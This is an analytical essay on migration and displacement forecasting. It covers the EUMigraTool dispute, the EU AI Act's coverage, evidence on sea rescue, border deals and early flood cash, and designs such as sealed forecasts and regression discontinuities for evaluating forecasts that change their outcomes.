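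The Department of Homeland Security described its model as an average of several statistical models, combined with expert judgement. Its inputs included past encounters, Mexican enforcement figures and economic data. The department did not call it machine learning, so the case is better evidence of how governments use forecasts generally than of how they use machine-learned ones.

### The dispute over EUMigraTool

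EUMigraTool, an EU-funded website that forecasts asylum applications for aid groups, raised the opposite worry, that governments would use its forecasts too eagerly. *Predicting migration flows with artificial intelligence* (July 2022), an investigation by the French news organisation Disclose, quoted two internal reports from ITFLOWS, the project that built the tool. Disclose had obtained the reports through a request for official documents. The reports warned that member states might use the data to create "ghettos of migrants", and that residents who heard about expected arrivals might become more hostile to them.

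Alexander Kjærum, who helped build the Council's own forecasting models and sat on the ITFLOWS users' board, told Disclose that some governments might use the information to "throw up more barbed wire". Frontex had supplied data to the project and named it among the EU research projects with the most operational potential. Cristina Blasi Casagran, who coordinated the project, replied that nobody would misuse the tool and that it would help direct resources to new arrivals. The consortium also objected that the two reports were drafts the Commission had not approved.

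The project's independent ethics board published its own criticisms that August. *GEN-Requirement No.6* (Mitrou, Fee and Poblet, 2022) asked for a plan to audit the tool, clearer safeguards against misuse and an explanation of how the developers had dealt with bias, for which "a disclaimer is insufficient". It also pointed out that a well-meaning user could do significant harm by taking a wrong forecast at face value. That risk applies to aid groups as much as to border guards, and restricting access to the tool wouldn't prevent it.

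Access Now's *Open letter to the ITFlows Consortium*, signed by thirteen organisations and six researchers the same year, went further and called on the project to withdraw the tool. The signatories accepted that the developers had good intentions, but thought their safeguards could not keep the forecasts away from authorities who wanted to stop people crossing borders. They also argued that Europe treats migrants badly because of its policies, not because it lacks information about who is coming.

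The developers kept the tool but limited who could use it. In 2022 the planned users included municipalities as well as aid groups, so some public authorities would have had access. By December 2024, Blasi Casagran and Stavropoulos described the forecasts as open only to humanitarian and civil society organisations, not policymakers. Yet every six months the project published a report on the tool's main findings, written specifically for policymakers. These reports probably gave officials little help in planning the next week's patrols, but they weakened the separation that the access rules were supposed to create.

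The project's human-rights researchers took a position between that of the developers and that of the letter. *Migration Predictions with a Pinch of Salt* (2025) accepts that trusted aid organisations can use forecasts to help migrants, but argues that state and EU agencies responsible for migration control and border security should have no direct access to the forecasts. The researchers also doubt that European governments pay for such tools mainly to prepare to receive people.

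How much harm authorities could do by misusing EUMigraTool depends on which part they use. Its main model forecasts monthly asylum applications by country, which is little help in predicting where a boat will land. Flee, another part of the tool, is more worrying because it can simulate a border closure, as Tschalaer, Xanthaki and Xanthopoulou note in *Human Rights Risks of Migration Flow Predictions and Policy Implications*. Such a simulation could help an aid group decide where to put a camp or a government decide which road to block next.

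There is no documented case of anyone using EUMigraTool to stop arrivals, so the critics' warning remains a prediction. The restrictions may have helped prevent such use, but the tool was also little used. The developers tried to merge it with the Council's Foresight model, but the Council had no capacity to take it on, and by December 2024 they had put the tool on hold. Keeping it from border agencies also did little to limit what those agencies knew, since Frontex and the Commission were already making their own forecasts.

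### Does the EU's AI Act cover migration forecasts?

The open letter appeared while EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. At the time, some members of the European Parliament wanted to ban forecasts that could help authorities stop border crossings. Tschalaer and colleagues noted that the proposed Act classed AI used in migration management as "high risk", a category with stricter rules on data quality, documentation and human oversight. In 2023 the Parliament proposed adding forecasts of migration movements and border crossings to that category.

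The final Act, adopted in 2024, neither bans such forecasts nor lists them as high-risk. Its section on migration covers four kinds of system that authorities might use:

- lie detectors and similar tools;
- systems that assess the risk a particular person poses, including the risk of irregular migration;
- systems that help examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits;
- systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except to check travel documents.

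All four concern individuals, while DynENet and the Commission's route model predict totals. A forecast could still become part of a high-risk system if, for example, officials used the expected number of arrivals from a country to rate individual visa applicants. Flee might fall outside the Act because its agents follow rules written by people. Tschalaer and colleagues similarly don't count it as AI, because it doesn't learn by itself.

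The distinction between individuals and totals makes sense for preventing discrimination against a particular applicant, but not for preventing harm from forecasts that change policy. A projection that leads a government to close a route could affect thousands of people without assessing any of them individually. The Act requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to address feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system later uses. That requirement doesn't generally apply to forecasts of migration totals, because they are not on the high-risk list.

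## Trials and natural experiments: whether aid and border decisions change displacement

A decision based on a forecast changes displacement only if it affects whether, when or where people move. Researchers have tested this for several kinds of decision that forecasts are meant to inform, including sea patrols, border deals and early cash aid. The studies below rely on natural experiments and statistical comparisons rather than random assignment, using events outside the researchers' control, such as rough seas or an aid agency's choice of payment company.

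### Rescue ships and rubber boats

Italy launched the naval rescue operation Mare Nostrum in October 2013, after more than 350 people drowned near the island of Lampedusa. Its ships often reached the edge of Libyan waters. A year later the EU replaced it with Triton, which at first stayed closer to Italy, and charities began sending their own ships. Critics argued that rescue was a "pull factor" that encouraged more people to attempt the crossing.

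Deiana, Maheshri and Mastrobuoni (2022), in *Migrants at Sea*, tested this with Italian police records for 1,612 days between May 2013 and October 2017. They used daily changes in wave conditions because governments tend to send rescue ships when crossings are already rising, which would make a before-and-after comparison misleading. Waves change for reasons unrelated to rescue policy, and they endanger a rubber dinghy much more than a wooden fishing boat.

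They compared days within the same week. In simplified form,

log of expected crossings = level for that week + ω × wave height.

Here ω measures how strongly crossings respond to waves. It can vary with the share of inflatable boats that week and with whether an intense rescue operation was under way. The estimates imply that during intense rescue, waves 10 centimetres higher reduced crossings by about 7% if all the boats were sturdy and by about 40% if all were inflatable. Before intense rescue, there was no clear difference between the two kinds of boat. The difference changed by −6.55 per metre of wave height between the two periods, with a standard error of 1.93, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. But the period before intense rescue lasted only 164 days, and few of the boats were inflatable.

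Records of boat types show the change more directly. Inflatables carried about 11% of people under the earlier, smaller patrols, and their share was about 60 percentage points higher after Triton expanded in May 2015. Rescue may not explain the whole increase, because Frontex also began destroying smugglers' boats, which gave smugglers another reason to use cheap ones.

Deiana and colleagues conclude that rescue led more people to attempt the crossing, almost all of them on inflatables. They inferred these additional crossings from an economic model rather than counting them. The model partly assumes the increase, because in it a better chance of reaching Italy persuades more people to pay for the journey. In the model, rescue can also make crossings less sensitive to waves, if only sturdy boats are available, or more sensitive, if smugglers can switch to inflatables. Either result could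 therefore have counted as evidence of more crossings.

The model also implies that an inflatable was less than a tenth as likely as a sturdy boat to reach Italy. Yet inflatables carried most people in 2016, when about 2% of those crossing died. Deiana and colleagues respond that recorded deaths reflect the boats and days that people chose, so they can differ greatly from the underlying risk, but a gap this large suggests that the model's numbers are rough. Deiana and colleagues also stress that their results are not a case for ending rescue, since cheaper boats let more people make a journey they wanted to make.

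### A forecast as the counterfactual

Rodríguez Sánchez, Wucherpfennig and colleagues (2023), in *Search-and-rescue in the Central Mediterranean Route does not induce migration*, used a forecast to answer the same question. They counted monthly crossing attempts by adding arrivals in Europe, recorded deaths and people whom the Libyan and Tunisian coast guards had returned. They then trained a model on the months before a change in policy and used it to predict the months after:

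estimated effect = actual attempts − attempts predicted without the change.

The model is a Bayesian structural time series that combines a trend, a seasonal pattern and the effects of outside conditions, such as conflict in Africa, commodity prices, exchange rates, weather and air travel to Europe. It gives little or no weight to inputs that don't help predict crossings in the training data. For the period after the policy change, it uses the actual values of these outside conditions, rather than forecasts of them, to estimate how many people would have attempted to cross if the policy had stayed the same.

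| Change in policy | Start | Attempts compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mare Nostrum | October 2013 | Slightly higher in spring and summer 2014, but within the margin of error |
| Rescue by charities | August 2014 | Very close for nearly two years |
| Libyan coast guard turns boats back in cooperation with the EU | January 2017 | Lower |

The third result makes the other two more convincing, because it suggests that the method can detect a real change in crossings.

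The method would fail if rescue affected the model's inputs, which include online searches for work in North Africa. If news of rescue ships led people to plan a crossing instead of looking for a job nearby, these searches would fall, and the model might attribute part of the effect of rescue to the job market. Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues repeated the analysis without the labour-market data and got similar results.

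The forecast would also be wrong if something else changed at the same time. Besides rescuing people, Mare Nostrum targeted smugglers and destroyed many of their wooden boats. If that reduced crossings while rescue increased them, the two effects could have cancelled out. The study would then have measured the effect of the whole operation correctly but missed the effect of rescue.

Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues argue that the model's close fit before each change supports its forecasts. But for Mare Nostrum, the model had less than three years of monthly data and more possible inputs than months. Its good fit to the past is therefore limited evidence that it can predict the future, as was the case for the neural network that memorised Jetson's training data.

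The forecast "without charity rescue" was trained partly on data from about ten months of Mare Nostrum, when the Italian navy was rescuing people. The test of charity rescue can therefore show whether charities increased crossings further, but not how many people would have crossed with no rescue at all.

Finally, rescue could have an effect even when a study finds "no discernible difference". Suppose the model predicts 10,000 attempts in a month, with a range of 6,000 to 16,000. If 12,000 people then try to cross, the result is well within the range, even if rescue attracted the additional 2,000.

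The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because smugglers can switch from wooden boats to rubber ones without carrying more people in total. There is strong evidence for the switch but only weak evidence that rescue increased the total. The results from Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues make a large, lasting increase unlikely but don't rule out a modest one. A forecast that led to more rescue ships would probably affect the total number of crossings less than it affected the types of boats used and the places where people needed rescue.

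### Turning boats back

There is better evidence that interceptions reduce crossings. *Strategic Choices of Migrants and Smugglers in the Central Mediterranean Sea* (Hoffmann Pham and Komiyama, 2022) studies the rise in Libyan interceptions from 2017, when the chance of rescue to Europe also fell. It finds that fewer people attempted the central route and that some migration shifted elsewhere. The later journal version also finds that boat size changed with the chance of a successful crossing.

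Discouraging rescue seems to have had a smaller effect. *#Portichiusi* compares daily crossings and deaths on three Mediterranean routes after Italy began discouraging rescue. It finds that crossings on the central route fell modestly "at best", while deaths there rose by more than four a day. Deiana and colleagues cite an earlier study by Fasani and Frattini in which EU border enforcement deterred crossings by land but not by sea.

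It is also hard to isolate the effect of one policy. In August 2017, Italy introduced a code of conduct under which charities would keep their ships out of Libyan waters unless people were in serious danger. Most charities refused to sign, and most of those that refused left the area. Crossings from Libya fell sharply, and the share on inflatable boats dropped from about 80% to 40%. But the EU had banned exports of inflatable boats to Libya a month earlier, and the Libyan coast guard was turning back more people.

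### The EU–Turkey agreement: blocked or diverted?

In the EU-Turkey Statement of March 2016, Turkey agreed to stop people leaving for Greece without permission and to take back those who crossed. In return, the EU promised concessions including €6 billion for refugees in Turkey. The European Commission called the sharp fall in crossings "proof of the Statement's effectiveness", but a fact-check on a University of Oxford (2016) blog questioned whether the agreement had caused it. Earlier in March, governments along the Balkan route had closed their borders to most migrants, which made reaching Greece less useful for anyone hoping to travel north.

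*Revolving Doors* (Mesnard, Savatic and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the agreement stopped people or diverted them. It used Frontex's records of crossings by nationality to compare each route before and after the agreement. It also used the share of each nationality's asylum claims that 31 European countries accepted to estimate which crossings were by likely refugees.

The agreement mainly blocked likely refugees and diverted other migrants to routes such as the central Mediterranean. Distance does not seem to fully explain this difference. Many refugees came from countries near Turkey, so another route would have been a long detour, but likely refugees from farther away also rarely switched routes.

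These results don't mean that the agreement reduced displacement, because a Syrian who could no longer leave Turkey was still a refugee there. A forecast of arrivals in Greece made just before such an agreement might have been far too high, while a forecast of the number of displaced Syrians made at the same time was still right.

*The impact of the EU–Turkey agreement on the number of lives lost* (Tafani and Riccaboni, 2025) estimates how many people changed routes. It arranges monthly crossings from 2011 to early 2017 in a table by nationality and route. To estimate crossings without the agreement, it treats the entries that the agreement could have affected as missing and fills them in from patterns in the rest of the table. From April to December 2016, actual crossings on the central route were about 2,000 higher than these estimates.

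That number is small compared with the fall on the eastern route. Refugee arrivals in Europe fell by more than 60% in 2016, even though crossings to Italy peaked that year. Tafani and Riccaboni warn that their estimate is approximate and probably too low, but even several times as many diversions would have offset only a small part of the fall.

They also estimate that the diversion led to 45 more deaths at sea, plus or minus 3. This margin looks too narrow, because the calculation depends on uncertain estimates of how many people were diverted and how dangerous each route was.

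### When the count changes but movement doesn't

A border policy can reduce recorded crossings without reducing departures if the records leave out people who are turned back. Deiana and colleagues count people who reached Italy from Libya or died on the way, but their daily data leave out those the Libyan coast guard returned. They report that the coast guard intercepted about 10% of migrants at first and 20% by the end of 2017.

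Suppose that 10,000 people leave Libya every month. If the share returned by the coast guard rises from 10% to 20%, crossings in the police data fall by 11%, from 9,000 to 8,000, even though just as many people set out. Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues include the people returned, so their count would stay at 10,000. They still found fewer attempts in 2017 than predicted, which suggests that departures did fall.

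Their measure, by contrast, overcounts people who try more than once. Someone who reaches Italy on the third attempt, after the coast guard has returned them twice, counts as three attempts but one arrival. If a forecast of high crossings leads to more interceptions, the number of attempts could therefore rise even if the number of people trying to cross stays the same.

Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues also warn that a growing number of border officials may have affected the figures. They don't measure this effect, so analysts can't use their study to correct a forecast's score.

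Rejecting asylum and visa applications can move people from a legal category to an irregular one. Czaika and Hobolth studied 29 European countries in the 2000s in *Do restrictive asylum and visa policies increase irregular migration into Europe?* They estimate that a 10% increase in asylum rejections raised the number of irregular migrants by 2% to 4%, and that a 10% increase in rejections of short-stay visas raised irregular entries by 4% to 7%. Some of these people would have come anyway with a visa, and others may already have been in Europe when they lost their asylum case. A government that responds to a high forecast by rejecting more visa applications could therefore increase the number of illegal crossings without increasing the number of people who come.

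### Cash before the 2020 floods in Bangladesh

*The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which a forecast triggered aid. In July 2020, the forecast water level of Bangladesh's Jamuna River reached a threshold the UN had set in advance. The World Food Programme then sent 4,500 taka, enough for about two weeks of food, to 23,434 poor households. The money arrived on average seven days before the local flood peak. In response to a severe flood the year before, similar aid had arrived 100 days after the peak.

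WFP had to pay quickly, so it used only one of the country's 16 mobile-money companies, bKash. Households on the same aid lists without a working bKash account received nothing, which gave Pople and colleagues a comparison group. They surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had chosen to pay and 2,235 that it had not. The two groups were similar in age, family size and housing, but the recipients had slightly more education. The researchers had no data on income or savings before the flood, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

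In the comparison group, 30% of households evacuated family members before the flood peak. The cash raised this by 3.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.3, so the likely range is about 1 to 6 points. If the estimate applied to all the households WFP paid, about 770 more would have evacuated someone. The share that moved livestock to safety also rose by 3.9 points, from 17%.

The evidence for the effect on evacuation is moderate. Neighbours face the same flood and may decide together, so 100 households in one village provide less information than 100 spread across many villages. When Pople and colleagues allowed for this, the effect on their overall measure of preparation was significant only at the 10% level. They don't report the same check for evacuation alone.

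A comparison of payment dates gives some evidence that the money itself led households to take precautions. Households paid on 30 July, usually too late to prepare, took about as many precautions as those that received no money. If recipients had simply been better at preparing, the late group should also have taken more precautions than unpaid households. But the difference between early and late recipients was statistically clear in only one of two analyses.

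The cash may have worked partly as a warning. WFP did not tell people a flood was coming when it checked their accounts, and only 60% of the comparison group reported receiving any early warning. Cash recipients were slightly more likely to report one. Pople and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of learning about the danger.

Evacuations count as displacement, so early aid increased displacement here in the short term. That was probably a good result, since people left before the water peaked. It is unclear whether the aid increased displacement over the whole flood. More than half of the comparison group moved at some point between the flood and the survey, which took place 10 to 12 weeks after the payments. The cash may have led some recipients who would have moved anyway to leave earlier, and the study's main results don't include its effect on later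 moves.

The trigger forecast was also unusually easy to score because it predicted the level of a river, which cash can't change. If WFP had used a forecast of evacuations instead, the payments would have changed the outcome it predicted.

### Foreign aid and refugee flows

Studies of aid to whole countries can miss any effect of the aid because donors often send more money where conditions are getting worse. Dreher, Fuchs and Langlotz (2019), in *The effects of foreign aid on refugee flows*, tried to solve this problem with data on 141 countries from 1976 to 2013.

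They used changes in aid that began with politics in the donor countries. Coalition governments tend to have larger aid budgets, and the countries that regularly receive a donor's aid benefit most from an increase. The number of parties in a European government should have little direct effect on whether people flee a country in Africa. If so, comparing regular and occasional recipients after such changes can show the effect of aid itself.

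Klaus F. Zimmermann's *Does Foreign Aid Stop Refugee Flows?* found no evidence that aid reduced the worldwide flow of refugees in the short term, but it did find effects in the very long run. Aid also led governments to encourage their citizens to return.

This is evidence against expecting a larger aid budget to reduce refugee numbers quickly. But it covers all official aid, including long-term development projects, and only people who crossed a border, so it can't show whether food or mediation would keep people at home in a particular district over the next three months.

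The American aid cuts of 2025 could provide a more direct test, because a decision in Washington, rather than conditions in each district, ended many projects at once. Researchers could compare displacement in districts that relied heavily on American money with displacement in similar districts that didn't. UNHCR's findings on Sudanese refugees suggest that cuts may increase returns, but don't show by how much.

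### Did displacement rise where peace funding fell?

The Danish Refugee Council's 2026 forecast report presents peace funding data as evidence that aid cuts directly affect displacement. According to the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV World, the Council found that peace funding fell by an average of 23% in 2024 in the five countries expected to have the most displacement in 2025, and rose by an average of 15% in the five countries where displacement fell the most.

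With only five countries in each group, one country can produce almost the whole difference. In this invented example, four of the five countries in each group had identical cuts:

| Country | Group with the most displacement | Group with the largest falls |
|---|---|---|
| First | −95% | +95% |
| Second | −5% | −5% |
| Third | −5% | −5% |
| Fourth | −5% | −5% |
| Fifth | −5% | −5% |
| **Average** | **−23%** | **+15%** |

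The averages match the Council's, but readers could learn almost nothing from them about the other eight countries. To judge the real comparison, readers would need figures for every country, including the countries in neither group.

The groups also seem to have different definitions. VOV World describes the first in terms of the expected level of displacement and the second in terms of the change in displacement. A country such as Syria, whose very large displaced population fell sharply in 2025, could belong to both.

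Even a consistent difference across many countries wouldn't show that funding caused it, because the prospects for peace could affect both funding and displacement. Donors may stop paying for peace projects when fighting makes them impossible and start new ones when a settlement looks likely. The largest falls in displacement in 2025 also had other obvious causes, including the end of the Assad government in Syria and the expulsion of Afghans from Pakistan and Iran. This comparison is therefore very weak evidence that peace funding reduces displacement, though it may well do so.

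### How strongly could a forecast change movement?

The studies support effects of very different sizes:

| Decision | Direction of the response | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| More rescue at sea | More inflatable boats; effect on total crossings unclear | Inflatables' share up by about 60 percentage points; no discernible rise in total attempts |
| Libyan interceptions | Fewer attempts and some diversion | A fall that Rodríguez Sánchez and colleagues call slight on their log scale |
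| EU–Turkey agreement | Likely refugees blocked, others diverted | About 2,000 people diverted in nine months; share of the overall fall due to the agreement disputed |
| 10% more visa rejections | More irregular entries | 4% to 7% |
| Cash before a flood | More evacuation | 3.3 percentage points, from 30% |
| More foreign aid | Fewer refugees, but only in the very long run | No short-term reduction found |
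| More peace funding | Unknown | No causal estimate |

These are responses to decisions, not to forecasts. The response parameter b from the arrivals example also depends on how much the forecast changes the decision. Roughly,

b = change in the decision for each additional person forecast × change in movement for each unit of the decision.

Suppose an agency pays one more household for every additional household it expects to evacuate. If the Bangladesh estimate applied, b would be about 0.033. If the agency forecast 10,000 evacuations, and that would have been correct without the payments, there would be about 10,330. The forecast would be about 3% too low, a much smaller error than Foresight or AHEAD typically makes. With retraining, the forecasts would also settle almost immediately.

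This estimate may not apply to conflict. People can see a river rising and may expect to return when the water falls, whereas fleeing an armed group can be dangerous and the displacement can last for years. Cash could help some families escape an attack and others afford to stay. The Akobo plan relied on dialogue to prevent violence, which could affect displacement much more than cash, but none of these studies measured the effect of dialogue.

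Border decisions could have much larger effects than early cash. But if a government would have made the same decision without a forecast, the first factor in the formula is zero, and so is b, however many people the decision stopped. The EU negotiated with Turkey after very large numbers of people had already arrived, so that case is weak evidence of how governments respond to forecasts. It is also unclear whether the American government would have adopted its 2023 asylum rule without a forecast, even though it cited one to justify the rule.

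Forecasts are also more likely to change the size or timing of a policy than to create a new one. A government might add two ships to an existing patrol or send them a month earlier. The studies of Mare Nostrum and the EU–Turkey agreement can't show the effect of such small changes, and that effect may not be proportional to the number of ships. Deiana and colleagues cite a report that smugglers followed Mare Nostrum's ships on a public tracking website. If the report is right, moving the same ships closer to Libya could change smugglers' behaviour more than adding ships near Italy.

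## Study designs for judging a forecast that changes its outcome

Successful early aid can make a good forecast look wrong. The table below illustrates this with 100 hypothetical cases in which the Council uses AHEAD's trigger of 1,200 additional displaced people. Each case covers one district for one forecasting period. The first column uses the error rates from AHEAD's hindcasts. Kjærum and Madsen don't report how the 69% of right decisions divide between hits (alarms followed by a rise above 1,200) and correct silences, so the split of 40 and 29 is an assumption. The other two columns show what the records might contain once people act on the alarms.

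| | Nobody acts | Aid prevents 10 large rises | Warnings cause 10 large rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| False alarms | 14 | 24 | 4 |
| Misses | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Correct silences | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| **Decisions scored as right** | **69** | **59** | **79** |
| **Alarms confirmed** | **74%** | **56%** | **93%** |

If aid keeps displacement below 1,200 in 10 of the 40 districts, those hits are counted as false alarms. The score falls from 69 to 59, even though the system worked as intended. If warnings instead frighten people into leaving 10 districts that would have stayed calm, the score rises to 79. An agency that looked only at accuracy would therefore rate the system highest in the case where the most people fled.

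The score also does not capture partial success. If displacement would have risen by 5,000 people and aid limits the rise to 2,000, the case still counts as a hit, even though aid kept 3,000 people at home.

The middle column doesn't prove that aid worked, either. As in the Akobo example, the model might simply have been wrong.

### What retraining on these records teaches the model

Suppose 2,000 people would have been displaced in each of the 10 districts, and aid reduced this to 800. Aid would then have lowered the average rise across all 54 alarms by about 220 people (10 × 1,200 / 54). A model retrained on these cases alone would lower its forecasts for similar districts by roughly that amount. A district that used to get a forecast of 1,350 would now get about 1,130, which is below the trigger, so the Council would send no early aid and 2,000 people might leave.

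Older data would weaken this effect, but AHEAD would also spread it, because it applies the same relationships everywhere. Successful early aid in one province would lower the forecasts for provinces that receive none.

In medicine, a prediction that treatment is futile can lead doctors to withdraw it. As a remedy, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and identifying cases in which doctors had no AI prediction or treated the patient despite a predicted poor outcome. For AHEAD, excluding every case with an alarm would leave 46 of the 100, mostly from calmer districts. The model would then have no recent examples from the places most likely to need a warning.

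### Medical models that stay accurate while harming patients

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital uses a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

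In an invented example, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 50% of those with fast-growing ones survive when everyone receives radiotherapy. If the second group then goes without it, their survival falls to 30%. The gap between the groups doubles, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that such harm didn't require unusually strong treatment effects.

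Van Amsterdam and colleagues also worked out when a change in this ability to separate cases, called discrimination, indicates harm. If nobody was treated before and the high-risk group now is, better discrimination means the treatment is harmful and worse discrimination means it helps. This matches the table above, where successful aid lowers the score and frightening warnings raise it. But the proof assumes a single yes-or-no risk factor, the same treatment for everyone beforehand and no change in the mix of cases. A new war would change that mix. They recommend the method only for investigating past harm, not for planning an evaluation.

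They also show that if a model's predicted risks match the observed frequencies both before and after doctors start using it, using it has not changed the predicted outcome for any group. Either doctors treat patients as they did before, or the changes in treatment make no difference to the outcome. For an agency trying to prevent displacement, a forecast that stays perfectly calibrated would therefore be a bad sign. The result matters less for aid that helps people after they arrive, as in Dédougou.

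A model can also hide later improvements in treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of a model that rules out a scarce life-support machine for patients with less than a 10% chance of survival. If the machine improves, doctors won't notice that it could now save some of these patients, because none of them receive it. Aid agencies could make the same mistake if they never tried mediation where a model predicted that people would flee anyway.

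### When records can reveal a forecast's effect

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) proved in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that an analyst generally can't find the effect of past forecasts just by adding them to the data if the model always gives the same forecast for the same inputs. Suppose every district with 30 violent incidents gets a forecast of 1,500. No district has 30 incidents and a different forecast, so the analyst can't separate the effect of the violence from the effect of people's response to the forecast.

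They identified three conditions under which the two effects can be separated:

- **The forecasts vary partly at random.** Districts with the same level of violence then get different forecasts. In simulations, even a little random variation was enough.
- **The model is more complex than the process it predicts.** If displacement rises in a straight line with violence but the forecasts follow a curve, any curve in the outcomes must come from the response to the forecasts.
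- **The forecasts fall into categories, such as alarm and no alarm.** Violence changes gradually from one district to the next, so a sudden jump in displacement at the trigger must come from the alarm.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested this on American census data with simulated effects of predictions added. When one of the conditions held, including past predictions in the data let them accurately forecast what would happen under a new model, but when none held, including the predictions made the results worse.

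Some of their assumptions fit displacement poorly. They assume that predictions don't change the model's inputs, but food aid sent in response to an AHEAD forecast would change food insecurity, which is one of AHEAD's inputs. They also assume that a prediction about one person doesn't affect anyone else, but people who flee one district often arrive in the next. The condition on complexity seems the least useful here, because nobody knows whether violence affects displacement linearly. Random variation and triggers are more promising, and both require agencies to save their forecasts.

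### Naming the policy and logging the response

A forecast is easier to score if it states which policy it assumes. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest something similar for bank loans. A high predicted risk of default leads to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely, so the bank could instead predict the risk at a given rate. The Council could likewise forecast that displacement would rise by 2,000 people without early aid, and by 800 if it starts a dialogue by a certain date. If the dialogue starts on time, the outcome should be compared with the forecast of 800.

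This shows which forecast to score, but not whether the dialogue worked, because the forecast of 2,000 can no longer be checked. The American projection of 11,000 border encounters a day had the same weakness. Forecasting the effect of dialogue would also require evidence that doesn't yet exist. Forecasters must also name the policy in advance, or they could blame every miss on a change in policy.

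A log of forecasts and responses would cost less. For each forecast, it should record:

- the figure, its range, the date and the version of the model;
- who saw it and when;
- what they had planned to do before seeing it, and what they then did;
- the outcome, and how thoroughly surveyors looked for displaced people.

The entry on earlier plans provides a baseline that aid organisations rarely record. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar idea, the "bureaucratic counterfactual", which is the rules and judgement an organisation would use if it had no model.

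A log can also show that people respond differently to the same forecast. Liu and colleagues describe a study of a 2011 Kentucky law that required judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. Judges became more lenient overall, but white defendants benefited more than Black defendants at the same risk level, a difference that a test of the score's accuracy would not have shown.

The main drawbacks of keeping a log are the staff time it takes and the security risk, since armed groups could misuse a file of local forecasts. A log can show that aid followed an alarm, but it can't by itself show what would have happened without the aid.

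### Sealed forecasts

A forecaster can also record a forecast based only on the data available at the time and keep it from anyone who might act on it until the forecast period is over. This measures how accurate the model is when nobody responds to its forecast. It doesn't remove the effect of aid that agencies send for other reasons.

Nobody can use the warning in a sealed forecast. The Council could limit this problem by sealing forecasts only for places where it has no staff or money to respond, but such places probably have fewer surveys and different conflicts. It could instead seal the forecasts of a new model while staff keep using the old one. That would be an easy way to compare the models, but the outcomes would still include people's responses to the old model.

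Sealed forecasts are more informative if they are chosen by lottery. In the example at the start of this section, about 74% of the sealed alarms would be followed by a large rise, compared with 56% of the alarms that the Council acted on. The difference would be an estimate of the effect of acting, and the 74% would be a fair measure of the model's accuracy.

### Comparing places just above and below a trigger

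Districts with forecasts of 1,190 and 1,210 should be much alike, but only the higher forecast sets off AHEAD's alarm. If many such pairs later differ in displacement, the alarm probably caused the difference. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It withholds no aid beyond what the trigger already withholds.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) used this design to evaluate an early-warning system that predicts which pupils will finish high school on time. The system ranked pupils well, with a c-statistic of 0.80. About 97% of the pupils it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those labelled high-risk.

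The state recommends that schools help high-risk pupils first, so labeling a pupil high-risk should make that pupil more likely to graduate and the label less accurate. The system applies the label when a pupil's predicted chance of graduating, plus a small margin, is below 78.5%. Pupils just below this cutoff were about 5 percentage points more likely to graduate than those just above it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12 points, so the system may have helped considerably or not at all.

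Such an estimate can also help explain a model's errors. The Wisconsin system's predictions were far too low. For example, white pupils given about a 35% chance of graduating did so about 80% of the time. Extra help could cause such a gap, but it is unlikely to explain 45 points if its effect near the cut-off is at most about 12, so most of the error probably came from the model.

The study had data on about 215,000 pupils, but only 1,888 were close enough to the high-risk cut-off to use. AHEAD's test in Burkina Faso had 315 cases in total, so a similar comparison would need many more, probably from several countries and years.

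An alarm also doesn't guarantee aid, especially when the Council waits for warning signs from the community. Suppose that early aid reaches 70% of districts just above the trigger and 20% of those just below, and that large rises in displacement are 10 percentage points less common just above it. The estimated effect of the aid is then

10 / (0.7 − 0.2) = 20 percentage points.

This estimate applies only to districts near the trigger that received aid because of the alarm. It also assumes that the alarm affects displacement only through aid, which would be false if news of the alarm frightened people into leaving. The comparison fails if staff who want funding raise a forecast of 1,190 above 1,200, so the log should include the original figure.

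### Randomising the timing or the costlier help

Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster randomised trial the best way to test whether a medical model is safe to use. Researchers randomly choose some caregivers to have access to the model, then compare their patients' health with that of other caregivers' patients. An aid agency could run a similar trial by giving forecasts to randomly chosen field offices. This would test the whole system, including whether staff pay attention to the forecasts.

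Similar trials have had mixed results. The Wisconsin study cites a trial in 73 American schools, where using an early-warning system for a year slightly reduced chronic absence but had no effect on suspensions or low grades. Liu and colleagues report that an advising programme using student data at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year trial. In another trial, caseworkers received computer recommendations on which employment programme would suit each jobseeker, but largely ignored them.

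An agency could also randomise the response to an alarm. Every district with an alarm could get the cheap first steps. A lottery could then decide which of those districts that also show community warning signs get relief supplies in advance. This would measure the effect of the supplies, including whether they attract people from elsewhere.

Researchers can also randomise the timing of aid. If half the districts get cash immediately and the other half six weeks later, researchers can compare displacement during those six weeks. They can't learn much about the long-term effect, because by then both groups have received the money.

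Either trial would need about 200 alarms, half with aid and half without, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 74% to 56% in the share of alarms followed by a large rise. If AHEAD made three forecasts a year for each of Burkina Faso's 45 provinces and 54% of those forecasts set off an alarm, there would be about 73 alarms a year and the trial would take nearly three years. With a trigger of 10,000 people, which 12% of forecasts would reach, it would take more than 12 years.

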